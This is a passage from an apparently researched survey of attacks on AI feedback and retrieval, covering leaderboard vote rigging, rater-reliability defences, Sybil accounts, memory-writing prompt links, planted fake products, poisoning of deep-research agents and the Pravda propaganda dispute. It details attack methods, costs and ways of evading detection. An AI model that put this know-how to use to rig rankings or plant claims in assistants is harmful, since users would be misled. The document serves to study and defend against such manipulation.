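The test shows that people who write one bad message tend to write others, but it's weaker evidence about malice. The crowdworkers had to say whether a message was "a good response", so the test could count a bored or confused user as a troll and would miss a polite attacker. It also didn't include any falsified feedback.

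SafetyMix is now mainly of historical interest. Its classifier is tiny and its users choose between two labels, whereas developers now train chatbots on comparisons between whole answers. Later researchers have therefore studied how attackers can rig such comparisons and how to estimate each rater's reliability.

### How many votes move a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the chatbots' names. To rank them, it uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score s and assumes that A beats B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). The ranking uses the scores that best fit all the votes. A high rank is good publicity, so a developer has a motive to cheat. The votes are the same kind of data as preference feedback, although they are used for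 ranking rather than training, and the operators have released enough of them for outsiders to simulate attacks.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with the site's operators on one such simulation. The attacker must first find out which model wrote each answer. Asking "Who are you?" often works, but the site discards votes when an answer contains a model's name. The attacker can instead send the same prompts to all the models beforehand and train a simple classifier on the words they use. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier recognised the target model more than 95% of the time.

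The attacker then requests comparisons until the target appears, and votes for it. Huang and colleagues simulated this using 1.67 million real votes.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes needed | Comparisons requested |
|---|---|---|
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The attacker spends most of the effort waiting for the target model to appear, because any one model is in only 1% or 2% of comparisons. A newly released model's ranking would be easier to manipulate, because it has few votes to outweigh and LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) provides for showing models more often while their scores are uncertain. At the time of the study, the operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

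Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to raise a target model's ranking without waiting for it to appear in a comparison. All the scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can help the target. If a close rival loses to a third model, for example, the rival's score falls and the target may overtake it. With 20,000 rigged votes, an attacker who voted only for the target raised it by about four places on average, while one who exploited every comparison raised it by about ten. The second method still gained five or six places when the target never appeared in a comparison.

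Rankings can be so close that very few votes decide them. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the most influential ones. Reversing three of these votes, or deleting five, put a different model in first place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports similar fragility in rankings for images, web design and search.

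A real attacker can't choose which past votes to reverse, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that changing votes at random hardly affected the ranking. But their result means that a change at the top is poor evidence of an attack, since a few careless votes in the wrong place could also cause it. The operator can reduce this sensitivity by treating two models as different only when the margins of error around their scores don't overlap. Under that rule, it took 13 times as many changes, on average, to swap two neighbouring models.

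### Comparing a voter with the crowd

Huang and colleagues proposed a statistical test for finding attackers. The test initially assumes that a voter is honest and shares the crowd's preferences. Under that assumption, the operator multiplies the probabilities of the voter's individual votes to get the likelihood L of the whole record, then computes T = −2 ln L. A larger T means a less likely record. To set a threshold, the operator simulates many honest voters and flags anyone whose T is matched or exceeded by fewer than 1% of them.

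Suppose a voter judges 20 pairs, and in each pair 80% of people prefer the same answer. An honest voter will side with the majority about 16 times, which gives T ≈ 20. Someone who votes at random will side with it about 10 times, which gives T ≈ 37. Only about 0.3% of honest voters would agree with the majority so rarely, so the test flags the random voter.

In the simulations, the test caught attackers who voted for their target and otherwise chose at random. Attackers easily evaded it by voting for the model ranked higher in the public ranking whenever their target was absent. Huang and colleagues then tried publishing slightly false scores, so that anyone copying the published order would deviate from the crowd's real preferences and reveal themselves. Adding more noise made attackers easier to catch but the ranking less accurate.

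Min and colleagues tested the same statistical check against their own attack. The check worked at first, but when the attacker cast about 20% of his votes normally, detection accuracy fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

Another experiment tested a filter that ignored any vote against a model that the existing scores gave more than a 70% chance of winning. The attack still gained six or seven places, down from about ten. The filter also discards honest votes for the model expected to lose, which makes it harder for an underrated model to rise.

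The test also flags honest users. Chatbot Arena's data contained 477,322 users, so a 1% threshold could wrongly flag nearly 4,800 of them even if everyone shared the crowd's tastes. Users with unusual tastes would add to that number.

Most voters also cast too few votes for the test to judge them. The 477,322 users cast an average of 3.5 votes each. In the example with 80% majorities, 4% of honest voters who vote twice would oppose the majority both times, so the test can't flag anyone with only two votes. The 696 votes needed to move a model from second place to first could come from 348 accounts that vote twice each.

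Users can manipulate a leaderboard while voting honestly. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) had simulated users choose prompts that suited the target model and then vote for whichever answer was better. They added up to 10,000 of these votes to a set of about 100,000. The model Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th when the extra prompts were in Hungarian, and as few as 500 added votes could change some models' ranks.

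Comparing these users' votes with other people's does not identify them, because other people would have voted the same way on the same answers. The operator could notice a surge in Hungarian prompts, but real Hungarians joining the site would look much the same. An attacker can also choose a less obvious category, such as prompts that require creativity or specialist knowledge. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts and giving each group equal weight, which limits any one group's influence whatever the users' motives.

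### What logins, limits and CAPTCHAs add to the cost

No test will stop an attacker who pays a large number of people to vote. Huang and colleagues therefore measured defences by how expensive they make an attack. If the attacker needs N actions and each account allows m of them, the cost is

⌈N/m⌉ × (price of an account) + N × (price of an action) + (cost of learning to recognise the model).

The brackets around N/m mean that it is rounded up to a whole number of accounts. Without defences, the attacker needs only one account and actions are nearly free, so the attacker pays only the last item, which came to about $440 in the experiments.

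Requiring a login makes each account more expensive, especially if the user has to link a phone number. A rate limit lowers m. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software, adds a small cost to each action because commercial services solve CAPTCHAs for a fee.

If an account costs $1, solving a CAPTCHA costs a fifth of a cent, and each account may request 100 comparisons, the attack that needs 45,000 comparisons costs $980: $450 for 450 accounts, $90 for 45,000 CAPTCHAs, and the $440 for recognising the model. Lowering the limit to ten comparisons per account raises the number of accounts to 4,500 and the total to $5,030. A company whose funding may depend on the ranking can probably afford this, but the operator also has 4,500 accounts to catch instead of one.

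The operator might raise the attacker's costs by refusing to count repeated prompts, because the attacker would have to learn how all the models answer each new prompt, at about $2.20 per prompt. If the attacker can reuse a prompt until the target model appears and he votes, he needs 696 prompts, for about $1,500. If the operator blocks every repetition, the attacker needs 45,000 prompts, for $99,000. The rule does little against a developer that has built a secret watermark into its own model and can recognise the model from any answer.

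Before the study, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. But honest users may behave differently if logins remove their anonymity, or may not vote at all.

Collecting more votes also offers some protection, but Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes an attacker needs grows only roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset.

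### Carelessness, minority taste and expertise

Malice is rarely the most likely reason that a user disagrees with the majority. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists culture, expertise, fatigue and the design of the rating page among the things that affect how people judge answers. The same answer can seem thorough to one user and long-winded to another. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data have no correct labels to check a rater against, so an operator can't simply count a rater's wrong choices.

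Researchers studied unreliable contributors long before chatbots. *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing* (2013) separated malicious workers from self-interested ones, who work honestly if it benefits them. It used reputation scores against the first group and rewards for the second. *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems* (2014) found that even rough information about workers' reputations helps a lot, but that a more advanced method, which weighs all the workers' answers together, can perform extremely badly when some workers are adversaries.

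Newer methods estimate reliability while the chatbot trains. *RE-PO* (2025) gives each rater a reliability, the probability that the rater's choice is correct, and gives less weight to choices that are probably wrong. Suppose the model gives a choice a 60% chance of being right. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, Bayes' rule raises that to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or 93%. If the rater's reliability is 0.2, it falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or 27%. At the start of training, the model gives every choice a 50% chance, so the weight of a choice depends only on the rater's reliability. As the model improves, its predictions matter more.

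The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, the estimates converge to the raters' true reliabilities. Outside those conditions the method is somewhat circular, because the model that scores the raters also learns from them. If attackers supply most of the votes on an obscure subject, the model will learn their answer and the honest minority will look unreliable, much as happened with the gaslight trolls.

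*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also uses estimated reliability to control how strongly each comparison affects the model. Only one of its two datasets identifies the rater behind each comparison. For the other, the researchers used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater, which they acknowledge may make the reliability estimates noisier. A company that detaches ratings from user IDs for privacy would face the same problem.

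An operator can also give users a hidden test. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), users compare answers from two models, and the operator already knows which model is better overall. Feedback from users who usually prefer the better model gets more weight. This should identify people who click at random, since they will choose each model about half the time. An attacker who cares about one brand can pass by choosing the better answer whenever the brand isn't involved.

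All these methods summarise each rater with one number or something close to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review by statisticians, argues that the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. Assessing raters separately on each topic helps with some of the innocent explanations, but not all.

| Rater | Agreement with others in general | Agreement on one particular subject |
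|---|---|---|
| Careless | Near chance | Near chance |
| Hostile to everything | Below chance | Below chance |
| Has an unusual taste in one area | Normal | Consistently low |
| Expert in a field the crowd misunderstands | Normal | Consistently low |
| Attacker with one target | Normal | Consistently low |

The last three have the same record. If the question has a factual answer, an operator can tell the expert apart by checking the facts. For a matter of taste, the operator needs evidence other than the votes, such as whether the accounts belong to different people.

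Discarding careless raters to improve data quality also changes what the model learns about harm. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer raters' questions without having a real opinion. They found that the resulting inconsistency leans in particular directions instead of averaging out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

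A system can limit the damage from malicious feedback without identifying which users are malicious. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that an adversary reverses at most C out of K comparisons, and gives less weight to comparisons in areas where the system is still uncertain. In the simplest case, the total loss during learning has one part that grows with √K, which would be there even if all the feedback were honest, and another that grows with C. Ignoring constants, the adversary's part is larger when C exceeds √K, which is 100 reversals in 10,000 comparisons or 1,000 in a million. The proof requires rewards to be a weighted sum of fixed features, so it doesn't cover a full-sized chatbot.

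### Many accounts that mostly behave well

Reliability scores are weakest against an attacker who runs many Sybil accounts and casts only a few false votes from each. Suppose honest users agree with the majority 80% of the time. An attacker has 100 accounts, and each casts 95 normal votes and five false ones that agree with the majority only 20% of the time. An honest account with 100 votes will agree about 80 times, give or take four. Each of the attacker's accounts will agree about 77 times, which is within that range. Together, the attacker's accounts will have cast 500 false votes, more than the 100 or 200 that changed a small model's beliefs in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments.

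The soft score from SafetyMix would make this worse, because an account's good record can protect a false vote. Suppose the classifier gives a false vote a 20% chance of being right, so a defender who looked at that vote alone would delete it. If the account's other votes average 0.9, the score with a = 0.5 is 0.55, and the vote passes a cutoff of 0.5. SafetyMix didn't cover this case, as its standard trolls lied 80% of the time instead of 5%.

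Pooling the votes of all 100 accounts exposes them. If the accounts were ordinary, about 8,000 of their 10,000 votes should agree with the majority, give or take 40. The actual number will be about 7,700, far too low to be chance. But the operator has to know which 100 accounts to pool. If it searches a million accounts for suspicious combinations, it will find innocent ones that look just as bad, because there are so many possible combinations. It needs some other reason to group the accounts, such as a shared payment card or network address.

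Accounts can also be linked by their source of funds. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a system in which people rate AI agents on public blockchains. The system blocks ratings from the address that owns an agent, but the owner can rate it from another address. The researchers looked for reviewers whose accounts shared a source of funds, and flagged 73.5% of reviewers on the Ethereum blockchain, 59.2% on BSC and 90.6% on Base. After they removed the flagged reviews, many agents had no ratings left.

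These percentages are for suspected cheats. People can share a source of funds innocently, for example if they have the same employer, and the study had no confessed attackers to check its results against. Most chatbot operators also can't see where their users' money comes from, especially on free accounts.

Mutual support can also link colluding accounts. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network of AI models that answer questions and rank one another's answers. For each pair of participants, the system records how often the first ranks the second in the top half. With 20 participants, this should happen about 53% of the time if the rankings are random. When the figure is far higher, the system gives that support exponentially less weight as the excess grows. An honest participant who consistently gives good answers will also earn frequent support, so a high figure does not prove collusion.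 The check also depends on colluders rating each other. Sybil users of a chatbot rate the chatbot's answers rather than one another's, so the nearest equivalent would be to look for accounts that repeatedly support the same unusual claim.

Fleisig and colleagues similarly recommend that leaderboards look for voters whose choices always help the same model, since an honest voter's choices should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. They concede that detection remains difficult if the attacker spreads the votes over a group or manipulates only some of them.

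## Measurements of steering in deployed assistants

Researchers learn less from studying assistants in public use than from simulations in which they assign the motives. Someone who monitors traffic can see attempts at steering but not whether they worked. A researcher who plants a false claim knows the motive and can observe the effect, but doesn't learn how often other people do the same. An auditor who finds a chatbot repeating propaganda still has to work out why the text was online and how it reached the chatbot.

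### Links that write to memory

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. Over 60 days they found 50 different prompts intended to make an assistant remember a company favourably. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor.

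The links typically sat behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Most major assistants accept web addresses that contain a prompt, usually after the characters "?q=". A user who clicks the button expecting a summary of the article opens the assistant in their own account with a prompt already entered, such as a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives the prompt as though the user had typed it. It writes the summary and, if its memory is on and no safeguard intervenes, also saves a note about the company. In later conversations it treats the note as one of the user's own preferences.

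This method leaves visible evidence because the instruction has to be in the link, where a mail filter can read it, and has to be worded to have a lasting effect. Microsoft's published search collects links to assistants' sites, decodes the prompts and reports any that contain "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite". All 50 prompts used wording of this kind, but that may be partly because a search for these words can't find prompts that avoid them. A marketer could write "keep in mind" instead, or use another language. The search will also match innocent links, such as one with a prompt to summarize an article about the future of farming, and Microsoft doesn't give a false alarm rate.

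The study counted attempts, so it doesn't establish how many people received the links, how many clicked, or how many assistants saved the note. The number 50 refers to distinct prompts, each counted once regardless of how many people it reached. Microsoft writes that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours.

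The marketers' intent to influence later answers is unusually clear, because they wrote it into the prompt and hid the prompt behind a button that promised something else. They may not have thought they were doing anything wrong, because the makers of free tools that add these buttons to websites advertise them as a "growth hack" for search engine optimization.

### Planting things that do not exist

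If a researcher invents a product, publishes material about it, and an assistant then recommends it, the recommendation almost certainly came from that material. The best-known case is the smart wristband mentioned earlier, the "Apollo-9", which China Central Television featured on its consumer-rights programme of 15 March 2026. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên, a GEO system called Liqing automatically published many expert reviews, industry rankings and customer reviews of the wristband. Two popular chatbots, which the programme did not name, then listed it among the top choices when asked about smart health wristbands. A man named Li, reportedly the system's owner, said that people in the GEO trade were basically poisoning AI.

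The programme demonstrated an effect, and the intent was clear. But its makers had little reason to include failures in a television demonstration. Without knowing how many chatbots and questions they tried, we can't say how often the method works.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, reported their failures too. The team, mainly from Fudan University in Shanghai, put a set of questions to ten assistants that search the web and recorded which sites the assistants cited. Between six and ten of each assistant's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users. For each assistant, the researchers chose the most-cited site where they could publish. This gave nine sites, because some assistants had the same one. In April 2026 they posted one article on each of three subjects to every site.

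Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* lists the subjects: a fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol", whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years, and a fictional keyboard. Each article contained markers, invented names, phrases or numbers that no assistant had produced before. The researchers asked every assistant five questions on each subject daily for a week. A citation shows that the assistant found the article, and a marker in the answer shows that it used the article's content.

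| Subject | Assistants that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (63%) | 66 of 205 (32%) |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |
| Opinion on programmers' jobs | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (19%) | 3 of 85 (4%) |

The last two columns make the attack look more effective than it was, because they leave out assistants that never cited a post and count the others only from the day they first did. Over the whole week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited a post and 7.5% repeated a marker. With about 335 answers per subject, roughly 39% of all answers about the concept cited a post, compared with 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the opinion.

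Liu and colleagues suggest that existing discussion diluted the planted opinion. An assistant can find many other views on programmers' jobs, but nobody else had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol. However, the researchers also asked different kinds of questions about the subjects, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Search Engine Journal reports that in a follow-up with ten more invented topics, nine drew at least one citation or marker after one post on each of three sites.

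The choice of site made a large difference. In five matched comparisons, an article on a site that the assistants often cited appeared in answers sooner than its counterpart on a rarely cited one. The best result on a rarely cited site took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week. The researchers also bought the service from a GEO vendor, which published 13 posts about another invented topic for $14. Within an hour, one assistant had cited a post and repeated its markers. This was a single purchase, so the usual success rate can't be estimated from it.

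The keyboard did much worse than Apollo-9, although both were invented products in crowded markets. This may be because Liqing published many articles of different kinds, while Liu and colleagues posted one per site. Apollo-9 may also have been a lucky case that viewers heard about only because the chatbots mentioned it.

### One sentence on a page that assistants already read

An attacker can add text to an established page instead of trying to get a new one noticed. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested this on deep-research agents, which run many searches for each question and write a long report from the results. The researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, and 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where users write the content. The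 agents also repeatedly retrieved the same pages for different questions. One retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

The researchers intercepted search results on their way to the agent and added a short recommendation, such as one for an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, without posting anything online. They added as few as 13 words to the excerpt that a search engine shows for one page. When the altered excerpt reached the agent, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the planted name. The page came up in 57% to 76% of runs, so the name would appear in roughly 22% to 39% of all reports. When the agent read an entire Reddit thread, of which the planted text made up at most 4%, the name appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports from runs where the thread came up.

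These effects were measured in a simulation that does not account for moderators deleting comments. Getting past moderators may be the hardest step, since Liu and colleagues rated Reddit among the more difficult places to post because it deletes content strictly and requires new users to first earn points from others. In response, Reddit said it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns and may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to prove that a person is behind them, according to *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* (Antipov, 2026).

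Some attempts to steer chatbots through real forums seem to be under way. After an early version of the Cornell paper became public, several online communities reported being targeted with text meant to manipulate chatbots, and a forum about medical supplements changed its moderation. The moderators had to infer the motive from the posts. Zhang and colleagues then estimated the possible damage using 460 questions about risky supplements. Altering one page made the agents recommend an invented compound in 10% of their reports.

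They also tried several defences. Discarding everything written by users stopped the attack but made the reports worse. Simple checks for anomalies in the retrieved text or the finished report did not reliably find the planted content, which is unsurprising because it can be a single sentence praising a restaurant in a thread full of similar praise.

### The same effect without an attacker

False claims can get into answers even if nobody plants them. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, the search consultant Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, for industry news. The answer described a September 2025 Google search update that never happened, and its two sources were marketing blogs with AI-written articles. Ray's theory is that one program generated the false claim and other sites copied it automatically. If so, it is an example of the "synthetic consensus"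 described earlier. An auditor who saw only the answer and its sources might well suspect a deliberate campaign.

Deliberate and innocent influence can also mix. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* describes how a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg uploaded two fake papers in 2024 about "bixonimania", a skin condition supposedly caused by staring at screens. Although the papers mentioned *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*, chatbots including Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real within weeks. Academics later cited the fake papers in peer-reviewed articles, presumably with no intent to plant a false claim, and chatbots that use those articles now get the claim from respectable journals.

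### Mapping a paid network

Since a single article reveals so little about motive, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, looked for coordination between accounts. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor, which gave them two accounts that they knew had published paid content. They searched for other brands that these accounts promoted, found more accounts that promoted the same brands, and repeated the process. An account counted as part of the network if it met at least one of three conditions:

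- it promoted several clients
- it shared titles with another account that promoted the same client
- it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts

This method identified 3,755 accounts on three publishing platforms. The researchers analysed 1,985 of them and estimated that these had published 466,357 promotional articles. On the video and article site Bilibili, the median account had nine followers, which suggests that human readers were not the main audience. The accounts also kept similar schedules. For the typical smaller client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when an account promoted the client, another account did too, compared with 29.4% if the timing had been random. Some pairs of accounts regularly copied titles from one platform to another, usually in about half an hour.

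Tang and colleagues checked their rule against 72 Bilibili accounts that a person had classified without seeing the signals. Precision and recall were both 92%. However, every account checked had already turned up in a search for a client's name, and the rule accepted about two-thirds of those that were still active. Paid accounts are surely much rarer on Bilibili as a whole, so precision would be lower if the platform applied the rule to every account. Even in this selected group, the rule accepted 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles, and the researchers had to exclude them.

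They then asked nine assistants the kinds of questions the articles were written to answer. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. Counting recognisable copies on other sites raised this to 7.2%, and counting every page that named the client raised it to 20%, though the last figure includes honest coverage. In answers to a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's client 52% of the time and a leading competitor outside the network 68% of the time.

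These figures measure attempts and exposure. They don't show what the assistants would have recommended without the network, and a popular brand could appear in half the answers without any campaign. How often an assistant named a client was also unrelated to how much the client had published. Competition may partly explain this. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of GEO research, found that promoters' gains can shrink when several of them optimise at once.

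One case comes closer to showing an effect on an assistant's answers. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming one bicycle brand, and many of the articles called it the "king" of a traditional hierarchy of makers. Baidu's assistant repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs, citing pages that contained it. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the first brand's title to commercial promotion.

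Tang and colleagues write that their data identify publishing behaviour rather than intent, since a brand may pay an agency without knowing how it operates. However, the way the network changed after publicity hints at intent. After the Apollo-9 broadcast used ranked lists as its example, such lists fell from 50% of the network's Bilibili promotions in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The bicycle campaign kept using ranked lists until September, then switched within days to other formats, including articles that called rankings misleading and then gave the brand's "real" standing. The network may have been evading detection, or its clients may have ordered something different. In either case, a filter trained on ranked lists would have missed most of the new articles, but the coordination between accounts was still visible.

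### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers have argued most about propaganda. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported. The group named the tactic "LLM grooming". A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers.

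In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Britain and Switzerland on 22 April 2025, with four separate runs for each chatbot in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

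The prompts that led to citations show how much depends on what the researcher asks.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims that major media had widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

An auditor who used only the first type of prompt would have reported 0%, and one who used only the third would have reported 13%, for the same chatbots on the same day. Averaging over chatbots also hides differences between them. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, which gave 80 answers to the last two types of prompt, so it must have cited the network in roughly 40% of those answers.

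Alyukov and colleagues attribute the pattern to data voids, a term from search engine research for subjects with little reliable text. Major newspapers have no reason to report that a particular laboratory in Armenia is not making biological weapons. If someone asks about that laboratory, the only matching pages may be the ones that contain the accusation.

Al Jazeera's opinion piece *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* argues that two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to provoke falsehoods or presented them as fact, and that NewsGuard counted answers as disinformation even when they included a warning that a claim was unverified. It adds that NewsGuard refused to share its prompts with journalists, so nobody could repeat the test exactly.

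Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap, though it's unclear how much. Alyukov and colleagues found about ten answers that did not support a claim but presented Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting these as repetition would raise their 5% to only about 7%, although other answers without Pravda links may have been just as vague. The two studies also tested different sets of chatbots, and developers may have corrected some answers after the press covered NewsGuard's report. In November 2025, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described a small retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's claims, including one that Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. But the Truth Social question had produced no Pravda citations in April either (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, appendix,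 *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*), so it's a poor test of whether the chatbots had improved.

Those who consider grooming a real threat reply that propagandists exploit data voids. An article in Lawfare describes how a story can spread through fringe sites until an assistant that summarises the web reinforces it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting these gaps. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some data voids may be artificial, but they think users will rarely encounter the problem because it requires both a very specific question on a poorly covered subject and a failure of the chatbot's safeguards.

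Their main argument against grooming is that it should have produced Pravda citations across all types of prompt, but they found them only for obscure claims. This is a reasonable test of whether the network had changed the models' general view of the world, but a weak test of deliberate planting through search. When Liu and colleagues planted text, it did well on a subject nobody else had written about and poorly where there was plenty of competition. The Pravda results show much the same pattern. A data void explains why an assistant found the page but not why someone published it, so the results are as consistent with a deliberate campaign that had limited success as with an accident.

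The evidence of intent in the Pravda case remains indirect. The American Sunlight Project's own researchers wrote of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Neither side knows how often real users ask such questions. The questions may be rare overall but common among people who have just seen the rumour on social media and want to check it. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies release aggregated data on chatbot use, which would help to settle how common they are.

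By late 2026 the debate had moved on to other governments. Columbia Journalism Review's October column *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* discusses a website that posed as an American think tank and published about a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with a named author. In August, *The Guardian* had described the site as part of an effort to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. A researcher at the Quincy Institute, a US think tank, traced it to an advertising firm that received nearly $1 million through subcontracts from the Israeli government. These payments are better evidence of intent than anything in the Pravda studies, but the column reports no measurement of whether chatbots' answers changed.

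### Why the route changes the remedy

Most of these effects appear to work through retrieval or memory, not training. The best evidence is their speed, since developers do not retrain large models every day. A link that alters an assistant's memory needs only one click from the user. Assistants began citing Liu and colleagues' posts between one day and just over five days after publication, and cited one of the purchased posts within an hour. They also linked to the planted pages, which they had evidently just fetched.

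Accounts of the Pravda network often confuse training data with material that chatbots retrieve when answering. The Alliance for Securing Democracy writes that the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) makes the same claim in its headline, but the article quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network infiltrates chatbots' "retrieved data". An auditor could often tell which route a false claim took by asking the same question with search and memory switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a retrieved page or a stored note; otherwise, the model probably learned it in training.

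Planted text that arrives through retrieval is much easier to remove than text a model was trained on. Once an operator drops a page from its search results or ranks it lower, the next answer can change without retraining. A user can delete a planted note from an assistant's saved memories, if he thinks to look there, and an operator can limit which text is allowed to create one. Data sanitization and certificates don't help against these attacks, because they protect the training data. A model trained on clean data will still repeat a planted page if its search finds nothing else.

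Deleting pages one by one does little against a campaign that publishes copies. Except for Baidu's and one other, the assistants in Tang and colleagues' study reached the network mostly through copies on other websites. The researchers recommend treating pages from one coordinated group as a single source, so that 20 versions of an article count once. An operator can do this without proving anyone's motive, and it would work equally well on the blogs that copied the imaginary Google update.

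In a true data void, however, the planted page may be the only source, so there is nothing better to rank above it. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn both users and the chatbots that rely on search when reliable information is scarce, and work with news organisations to fill the gaps in advance. Discarding user-written pages would make some voids worse, because a forum may be the only place where anyone has discussed an obscure product honestly.

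A page that an assistant retrieves today may also end up in a later model's training data, where, as the Columbia Journalism Review column points out, its source is no longer visible. None of these studies measured whether that happened, but an operator who removes a planted page from its search results should also exclude it from the next training crawl, while the operator still knows the page's address.

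## Case reports of operators responding to manipulation

The company that runs an AI system can see things that outside auditors can't, such as which accounts sent which messages and who last changed the system's settings. A few companies have described incidents in which they had to decide whether someone had manipulated a system. Their reports are short and hard to verify, but they concern real users rather than simulated ones.

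### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to talk like a good-natured young American. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, and within hours it was posting similar material. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft, then apologised and also called it a coordinated attack. According to PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed*, he wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

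Neither of them explained how Microsoft knew that the users were coordinating. Many rude messages don't prove coordination, since people were often rude to Meta's BlenderBot 3 with no sign of a plan. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, names users of the anonymous message board 4chan as the attackers. If they organised the attack in public threads, Microsoft could have learned of the coordination by reading them.

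It's also unclear how much Tay learned from them. Tay had a "repeat after me" command that made it post whatever the user typed next, so an offensive tweet produced this way doesn't show that the attackers had changed the model. Offensive tweets to people who had not asked for them would be better evidence. The MITRE entry, as copied in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, states that attackers used the command to skew the data Tay learned from, and that Tay later repeated offensive language unprompted to innocent users.

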